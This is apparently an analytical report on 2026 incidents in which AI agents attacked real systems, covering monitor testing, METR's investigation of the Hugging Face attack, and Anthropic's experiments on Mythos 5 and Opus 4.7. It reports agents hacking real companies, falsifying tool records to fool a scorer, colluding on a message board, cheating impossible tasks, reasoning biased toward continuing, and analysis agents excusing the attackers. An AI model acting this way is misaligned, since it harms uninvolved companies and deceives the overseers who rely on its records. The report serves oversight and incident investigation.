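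The test should also include harmless runs that closely resemble the incidents, such as long hacking exercises in which the agent failed but stayed within bounds. Using ordinary office tasks instead would make the false-alarm rate look too low. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor raises a false alarm in fewer than one run in 100, testers would need about 300 harmless runs without an alarm.

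The transcripts should then go through the whole monitoring process, including any sampling, the second-stage filter and human reviewers who don't know which runs are incidents. The most useful result would be the share of incidents in which someone raised the alarm before the first serious harm. The Mythos 5 and internal model cases show that a flag rate per action can't measure this. Testers could also replace the reasoning in some transcripts with confident excuses for the same actions, then check whether this stops the alarms.

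Outsiders have done some of this work. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's offline monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Attacking a monitor reveals more about it than reviewing documents does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's case on METR's behalf, was based solely on the company's internal report.

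Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other developers can run their monitors on it. It will probably become less useful as a held-out case, because developers will tune their monitors on it and future models may be trained on it. New incidents will provide fresh cases, but developers can also stage incidents in simulated environments, where an agent can react to a block without reaching a real company.

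## How far the transcripts and the investigation can be trusted

Transcript searches, timelines and monitor replays can all produce wrong results if the transcripts are incomplete or false. The best evidence of this comes from the Hugging Face incident, because outside investigators estimated how much of the record they had and discovered that agents had falsified parts of it. Their report needs scrutiny too, since they worked on OpenAI's premises, relied on data OpenAI supplied, and used an OpenAI model to read it.

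### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out the investigation. OpenAI first gave them two days on site at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

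The two organisations agreed on seven questions: which models took part and whether OpenAI intended them for release; what instructions the agents had; what they did, and in what order; how they reasoned; whether they concealed their actions; whether they worked together; and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI added the last question. It is a fair question because many of the tasks are impossible, but it is also the one most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

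Everything else was out of scope, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation also didn't cover the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. For anyone assessing oversight, the most important exclusion is the effectiveness of the safeguards. METR thinks OpenAI's production classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it mentions this only in passing, and nobody on the team tested it.

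OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This makes it hard for OpenAI to cut an important finding without anyone knowing, though readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. One of the noted removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100, so some of the public evidence is paraphrased.

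The investigators could not use the research prototype behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", which kept its own researchers out as well. The investigators could read what the agents had done and written, but they could not rerun the model with different instructions to see whether its behaviour changed. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests mostly on the agents' own reasoning.

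### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. Its staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts chosen this way are good for studying the break-in, but not for working out how many other agents took part.

To measure the gap in the transcripts, METR checked them against the agents' message board, which was a separate record. If the transcripts were complete, the investigators should be able to find where an agent wrote each message. They drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each.

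On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the search found authors for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. By then, the investigators had drafted two versions of their report.

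OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the selection was simple and open to inspection, consisting of every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and, for 93 of them, found the exact action an agent had used to write the message. For six more they found the agent that had probably written the message but not the action, and they could not trace the last one.

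METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. The author was found in 99 of 100 cases, which gives a lower bound of just over 95 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so "well over" is a best guess. The transcripts record a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90 per cent, because some stop early and others have gaps where an agent's environment reset itself. A reset also returned the agent to an earlier state of memory, and one agent later came across its own messages on the board and noted that it did not remember sending them.

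The check covers only messages that were still on the main board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Agents also communicated in other places, though OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of their unsanctioned messages within the package service. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the machines running that service, so they could probably delete messages, and the check would miss any they deleted. METR considers serious alteration unlikely, because the attempts it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to do it.

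The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed these from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a reply from a website. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The test also over-represented stretches with many known times. The reconstructed order of events is therefore reliable from hour to hour, but a weak basis for deciding which of two agents did something first.

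The fuller data changed the findings considerably. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the records. Earlier in August, METR had offered to proceed with the incomplete data if it could describe the limitations, and OpenAI had accepted. If they had published on that basis, readers would have known that data was missing, but not that some of the existing data was false.

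### Falsified records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain tool records that an agent falsified. These records show a command or result that differs from what really happened. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to deceive human investigators, but the false records can still mislead anyone who reads them.

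All the cases of falsification METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the agent ran a trivial command whose result was plainly impossible, then wrote excitedly in its reasoning that the trick had worked. METR also looked for subtler falsification and for agents that had falsified many records to achieve something, but found neither. Some agents tried to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, but apparently none had succeeded by 13 July, when the investigation period ended.

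These negative findings depend on how well the search worked. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified records, and the dedicated search that followed missed at least one known case, by the agent that had founded the message board. METR argues that crude tests are far from tampering that leaves no trace, and that if agents had progressed from one to the other, some intermediate cases should have turned up. This argument is sensible, especially as the agents discussed their progress openly on the board. But it assumes that the search would have caught the intermediate cases, and METR accepts that it can't rule out subtler ones.

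In these 96 transcripts, the agents had altered the record of their actions but not their written reasoning, so investigators could not rely on their usual practice of trusting recorded actions over reasoning. A search found no agents planning to doctor their reasoning. This puzzled METR, since a scorer with the whole transcript could have read the reasoning too. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the models may have learned to write it without regard to who reads it. If so, a developer that does train on the reasoning could lose the clue that exposed the falsification.

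The best protection is a record that the agent cannot reach, such as a tamper-resistant log. Records kept by other organisations also help. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder. METR compared the transcripts with Hugging Face's account on one point, the date the company locked the agents out, and the dates matched. Comparing all the actions in both records would be a much stronger test of the transcripts' accuracy.

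### Using AI to analyse AI

The investigators could not have read the transcripts themselves. METR says most are very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were five million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours for one transcript and more than 160 working years for all 1,300. OpenAI's models could process the same amount in about 16 minutes at the highest speed the company allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute.

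METR gave most of the transcript reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed teams of other agents. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the excerpts were hard to understand out of context, and METR admits that it often had to defer to the agents' judgement.

Some of the analysis agents' judgement was poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

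A more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and the agent proposing it might have believed the owner had too.

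Some of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had cooperated with other agents on work they knew was out of bounds. METR can't rule out that its analysis agents lied or shielded the agents they were reading about. It found no instance of this but is not confident that it would have noticed.

This weakness affects some findings much more than others. Anyone can check a quoted message against the original, and a sympathetic reader could not have invented a break-in that Hugging Face also recorded. Small sets of results are also fairly safe, because people can check every case. One search for agents that had considered warning a human about what was going on returned ten cases. Only three to six were real, and none of those agents went on to raise the alarm.

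Claims that something hardly ever happened are the least secure. METR reports that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, but this rests largely on an analysis agent's own summary of its search. An analysis agent inclined to excuse other agents would tend to produce that result. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, which adds some support, though less if they also relied on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts.

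Even with this help, the investigators had little time to read the results of three of the 12 searches they ran across the full collection. One of the three was about evading security checks, so the report's examples on that subject come from the earlier, smaller collection. A second model from another developer might have caught some of the excuses, and disagreements between the two models would have given the investigators a list of passages to read themselves.

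### Asking the model what it did

An easier way to find misbehaviour is to ask the model about it afterwards. AISI tried this with models that had attempted to cheat in its cyber tests. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks these models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a lie.

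An admission is still useful because it shows investigators where to look, but a denial is much less useful. Suppose a model cheats in one run in ten, admits it half the time when asked, and never confesses to something it did not do. After a denial, the chance that it cheated falls only from 10 per cent to about 5.

Reading the chain of thought has a different drawback, since the relevant reasoning may not exist. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write before each action, and AISI found that it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. Outsiders may also be unable to see reasoning that does exist. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this part of its study because it could not see their full reasoning. The problem is likely to grow, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems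 without visible reasoning.

A transcript can mislead readers even when it contains a lot of reasoning. In July, Anthropic took Claude's statements about a simulation at face value and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September, after closer reading and experiments, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the company "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed. Direct questions did not settle the matter, partly because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

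Anthropic's first analysis, its offline monitor and METR's analysis agents all made much the same mistake of accepting an agent's account of its own behaviour. Early disclosures are especially prone to this because the agent's written reasoning is the quickest evidence to collect, while the experiments that might contradict it take weeks.

### The dispute over independence

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation mostly praised the investigators but objected to the terms they worked under. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and computing, and kept the right to redact. It could also decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident. Some critics compared this unfavourably with air-crash investigation in the United States, where the National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence and decides for itself what to investigate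 and publish. One critic argued that if AI companies will not accept similar terms voluntarily, the law should require them to do so after any sufficiently serious incident.

METR defends the decision to take part. It says that involving outside researchers early, while the company is still investigating, is very valuable, and it calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It also thanks OpenAI for answering questions and collecting data during a busy period.

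METR admits in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, but this is a good reason to rely more on the report's facts than on its tone and emphasis, on which OpenAI also gave feedback.

The critics are right that OpenAI had far more control than an airline has over a crash investigation, but the report is still much better than having only OpenAI's version. METR's tracing exercise showed that the first sets of transcripts were badly incomplete. OpenAI then provided more, which led to the discovery of the falsified records. A company that wanted a whitewash would have had little reason to allow the third visit. However, the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate, and a company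 with more to hide could have declined.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for its own four incidents. According to Anthropic, the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI first planned, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary.

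In October the arrangement expanded to cover more than incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and sets out what evaluators need, including expertise and independence. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

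Two of METR's publications show how different terms work in practice. The first is its October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the review under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or block it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

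The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That conclusion therefore has to be reconsidered with every stronger model. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

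The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much deeper access. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

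| METR's work | What METR could examine | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, but not the main model | Redact non-public information | Some details, including how it trained the main model |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the report only | Redact or veto | Nothing |
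| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November | High access to internal information | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw more with deeper access, but readers had less to check. This may be partly because a company's research methods are more valuable to competitors than a review of its risk report. Still, the public has to rely more on METR's reputation when a company removes more of the evidence.

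This makes METR's independence more important. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to the people under audit, such as having lived with or dated them, would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

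The comparison with accountants partly favours METR, because companies pay their auditors, whereas METR refused payment from OpenAI. The October review also suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic. But Gyges has the stronger case on authority. The October terms came a month after the article and answer part of its complaint by removing the veto, but Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and no outside body can require it to continue.

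Outsiders can rely less on trust if they have something they can test for themselves. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic took a step in this direction by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript, because anyone can now check the company's reading of it.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

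METR proposed a more ambitious kind of investigation in July, before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious incidents or at least review them in depth. They would first establish the facts, including which safeguards were running and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had emerged suddenly. They would also assess whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with it.

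For a full investigation, investigators would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts, run every model involved, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also do ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

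By that standard, the Hugging Face investigation was a good example of the narrower kind. The investigators had interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts, but they could not examine the training or run the main model. OpenAI had locked the model away, which was a reasonable precaution after the model drove an attack on another company. OpenAI describes the model as encrypted and has not announced deleting it, so a later investigation could still run it under tight containment if OpenAI restored access.

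## Working out why the model acted as it did

Anthropic could rerun the models from its own incidents, which METR's investigators could not do at OpenAI. It restarted the models from chosen points in their transcripts, changed the evidence they were shown and recorded what they did next.

The cause of the behaviour matters for oversight because it determines which safeguards need fixing. If an agent mistook the internet for a simulation, its developer should fix the network and the instructions. If the agent would have attacked real companies anyway, those fixes would not solve the main problem.

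### Six explanations

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a simple explanation in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, developers built agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments, and the agents did what they were asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, instead suspects a persistent tendency, not a quirk of one company's training. Agents from several developers took routes that nobody had authorised, although the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent this.

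Both views are too broad to test as they stand. The table splits them into narrower explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Safeguard it implicates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest confusion: the agent mistook real systems for simulated ones | Good evidence that a target is real makes the agent stop | Accurate instructions and a properly sealed network |
| Biased reasoning: the agent read evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing | The same model reads the same evidence differently once it has a plan to defend | Monitors that don't rely on the agent's reasoning |
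| Recklessness: the agent pursued its task even though this could cause harm | The agent carries on after accepting that a target may be real | Network limits and live monitors that block the action itself |
| An impossible task | Misbehaviour clusters on tasks with no solution, and an approved way to quit reduces it | Checks that tasks can be solved, and a working exit |
| Habits rewarded in training | The behaviour becomes more common during training and appears in other tasks | Reviews of training tasks and how they award points |
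| Influence from other agents | Agents that rarely misbehave alone do so after seeing others do it | Isolation between agents |

Several of these causes can operate at once. An impossible task might prompt an agent to look for a workaround, a habit from training might determine which one it tries, and biased reasoning might lead it to continue. Investigators therefore learn more by removing one cause at a time and measuring how the behaviour changes than by looking for a single cause.

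### Four methods

Reading the chain of thought is the quickest method, but a model doesn't write down everything that affects its actions.

After a run has ended, investigators can also cut the transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question from a human and record the model's answer. The answer depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

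Investigators can turn resampling into an experiment by editing the transcript first. If two copies differ in one detail, that detail is the likely cause of any consistent difference in what the model does next. For longer continuations, Anthropic had another Claude model make up the tool outputs, and these may not be realistic. Each copy also contains the agent's earlier actions, so the model may misbehave partly because the transcript already shows it misbehaving.

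Interpretability methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anthropic used two of these methods. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent, but the description can include made-up details. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, so it only produces scores for single words.

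Anthropic puts most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is debatable, because both depend on the model's account of itself, and such an account misled the company in July. Resampling measures what the model does, although AI graders classified most of the results. A grader that is too strict will distort every rate, but it should distort the rates in different conditions in much the same way, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

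### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, so the agent had some reason to take the first websites it reached for imitations. To find out whether the later evidence was simply too subtle, Anthropic showed separate instances of the same model each tool output by itself. They judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the agent's reasoning clearly did so in only three cases, or about 1 per cent. It treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the issue in the other 27 per cent. (Three cases at 1.1 per cent imply a comparison of about 270 outputs, although the run had about 1,880 actions.)

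The comparison is a little unfair to the agent. The separate instances had not read that there was no internet access, and they had to answer a question that the agent was free to ignore. But leaving out the outputs the agent ignored raises its figure only to about 1.5 per cent, and the instructions can't easily explain the rest of the gap. Suppose the instructions justified starting with a 1 per cent chance that the internet was real, and each clue was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent clues, the chance would be 91 per cent. An agent can avoid this conclusion, as the internal research model did, by supposing that somebody has copied the entire internet, but that theory fits any clue, which is a good reason to distrust it.

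The timing also counts against honest confusion. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88 per cent, shortly after the agent committed to publishing the malicious package. It had fallen to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the package. Meanwhile, the agent had seen more signs that it was on the real internet.

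The answers also depended on things other than evidence. Anthropic raised the share of answers admitting possible harm from 13 to 27 per cent just by promising the model privacy. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 2 per cent or less, without any new evidence, when the questioner asked why it was going ahead.

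Signs that the target was real affected what Mythos 5 wrote much more than how it acted. Anthropic resampled from action 67, just before the model committed to its plan. With the transcript unedited, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of resamples. When Anthropic added signs of a live system, such as genuine certificate details, this rose to 88 per cent. Yet the model took actions outside the sandbox about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs.

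This is the best evidence of recklessness because it holds whatever the model believed. An agent that accepts it may be attacking strangers has a reason to stop, even if it thinks the chance is small. But Mythos 5 was not wholly indifferent. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never went ahead by its original route, although in 22 per cent of resamples it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. It stopped when it was told the system was real but not when it only strongly suspected so, and real systems seldom come with such a statement.

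A plain reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope also worked, but its effect soon weakened. The model stopped in 90 per cent of resamples when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 55, 45 and 40 per cent when one, two or three of its own turns followed. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the agent's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. Editing the transcript may have strengthened the effect, because a reminder followed by three unchanged turns makes it look as though the agent has already ignored it three times. A sentence about scope at the start of a run of 1,880 actions would probably have lost much of its effect by the end, so repeating it just before risky actions should work better.

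The interpretability results are the weakest part of the case. When the agent wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the T-lens picked up words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6 per cent of positions, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text. For 44 of the 234 actions with such reasoning, an NLA description suggested that the environment was real. The model may have registered doubts that it did not write down, or NLAs may produce such descriptions about one time in five even when the model has no such doubts. Running NLAs on a genuine simulation would help to settle which. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive by themselves.

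### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the systems it met were part of the simulation, and that this was arguably reasonable, but the same post included evidence against this view. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then dismissed this concern on poor grounds. It did not recognise the genuine authorities behind the websites' security certificates, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. In July, Anthropic still lacked a comparison showing that the same model could read such signs correctly.

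Anthropic had also cited the internal research model's behaviour as a hopeful sign, because the model recognised that a company was real and stopped without prompting. When Anthropic later resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 57 per cent chance of continuing for 100 actions. If its choices were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

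However, recognising the company did affect whether the model stopped. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. This model also showed a milder form of the bias seen in Mythos 5. In its reasoning while testing whether the internet was real, it counted 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas separate instances counted 66 per cent.

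By September, Anthropic had withdrawn the claim about belief and named biased reasoning and recklessness as the failures. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, so it did not claim that Claude knew the truth. The new diagnosis was about how the model handled evidence, which experiments can test. It also meant that more repairs were needed, because sealing the network would have been nearly enough if the July account had been right.

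### Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic interrupted the attack to question Opus 4.7, the model said 89 per cent of the time that its target was a real company. But it also claimed 75 per cent of the time to have authorisation, usually reasoning that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. Anthropic then edited the transcript to see which kind of evidence would make the model stop.

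| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass logins | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Firm message to the agent prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

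Evidence about authorisation had a large effect on the model's behaviour, while evidence of realism had almost none. But the model had to draw its own conclusion from the registration record, whereas both authorisation cues stated what it must not do. Mythos 5 also ignored hints and obeyed a blunt statement, so the contrast between the two models is smaller than it looks. They may share a weakness in inferring unstated limits, even though they follow explicit ones.

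Opus 4.7 fits Mitchell's description fairly well. It had an instruction to hack, no stated boundary and a target with nearly the right name, and it stopped when somebody gave it a boundary. It was still reckless, because when Anthropic asked it to weigh three possibilities, it put the chance that the target was a real company unconnected to the exercise at 25 per cent on average. An agent that sees a one-in-four chance of attacking an uninvolved company ought to check, but its reasoning included questions about ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

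### Tasks without a solution

The internal research model looked for other systems only after its assigned target had shut down. Anthropic resampled from that point with a new instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to think a fault had made the task impossible. The model quit within four turns every time. From a later point, where it had been debating whether the internet was real, only 40 per cent of resamples quit within ten turns. An approved exit therefore works better before the agent has found something else to try. The early version of Opus 4.6, which tried repeatedly to give up and couldn't, fits the same pattern.

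OpenAI's evidence covers far more agents but is observational. The 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks are only 22 per cent of the benchmark's 898, yet they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 made up 7 per cent. Per task, the rate was about 47 times as high for the unsolved ones:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A ratio this large makes it very likely that difficulty had something to do with the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused it. Agents that can't solve their tasks keep running after others have finished, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. Agents with unsolved tasks may therefore have dominated the board partly because they had more time to find it. Agents also used the board to ask for help, which an agent with an easy task has little reason to do. Some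 of the 198 tasks may also be extremely hard rather than impossible.

OpenAI could test the explanation by taking tasks that agents normally solve, making a random half of them impossible and giving every agent the same budget. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides part of the answer. In its experiments, agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tricking the test and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 4 of 60 agents working alone cheated. An impossible task is evidently not enough to make most agents misbehave when they are allowed to give up, though these agents could make only 20 tool calls each, and some agents in the real incidents worked for days.

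### Habits from training

When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found agents earning rewards for the kind of behaviour that later caused problems. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied the answer. Another had to make a social media post show a particular update time but had no tool for setting it, so it gained administrator control of its environment and changed the time directly. In both cases, the reward made similar behaviour more likely in future.

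Out-of-bounds probing also became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data without permission, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of legitimate training in which agents used an official tool to work together. Habits rewarded in training would produce this pattern, but so could the growth in capability that training brings, because a more capable agent will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them.

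Anthropic did not find the same rise in its training records. Its classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in about 2 to 4 per cent of episodes across five models, and the rate stayed flat or fell during training. In the most common form, the model argued that breaking a rule was fine because the tests would not check for it. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. It was right about that, and a model that spends much of its training in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

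A controlled comparison gives better evidence that training matters. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of alignment tasks, including some that rewarded the model only for accepting that it could not finish. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the copy they both started from. The result shows that training can reduce biased reasoning, but not what originally caused it, and Anthropic has not found the cause.

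Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment tasks of this kind, but chose a version without them because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. Anthropic had also trained the chosen version with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. This complicates the comparison, since a model that has learned to ask fewer questions may also be less likely to check whether a target is in scope.

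Hobbhahn points out that several developers have had the same problem. Training could explain this, because the developers all reward models for completing tasks. However, some of the incidents at different companies came from the same testing partner's scenario, so they are weaker evidence of a general tendency than the same number of independent incidents would be.

### Influence from other agents

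In the Hugging Face case, METR's analysis agents labelled the reasons that 100 attacking agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Ninety-seven cited getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited getting solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 cited helping their peers. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

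Those last two figures may understate the influence of other agents, because an agent need not write down everything that influenced it. One agent came close to doing so when it wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent of the board's active agents after one of them showed that the attack worked. But the agents learned at the same moment that others were attacking and how to attack, and METR could not separate these influences by reading transcripts.

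Vaid's experiments come closer to separating the effect of being permitted to cheat from the effect of being shown how. In the team versions, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record held only honest work, 4 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 94 per cent when it included a teammate's accepted cheat. When Vaid added a note that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, which suggests that agents took the label as permission. Permission had an effect even without a cheat to copy. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such instruction.

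Seeing how to cheat also mattered. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Rejecting a cheat shows other agents that it isn't allowed, but if it stays in the record, they can still learn how to do it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

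Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. The agents attacking Hugging Face were unlikely to receive a warning, since METR found that very few of them objected and none tried to alert a human.

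The influence seems to come mostly from the conversation itself. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32 per cent. This resembles the momentum that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. Handing long tasks to a fresh agent from time to time may therefore be a safeguard worth testing.

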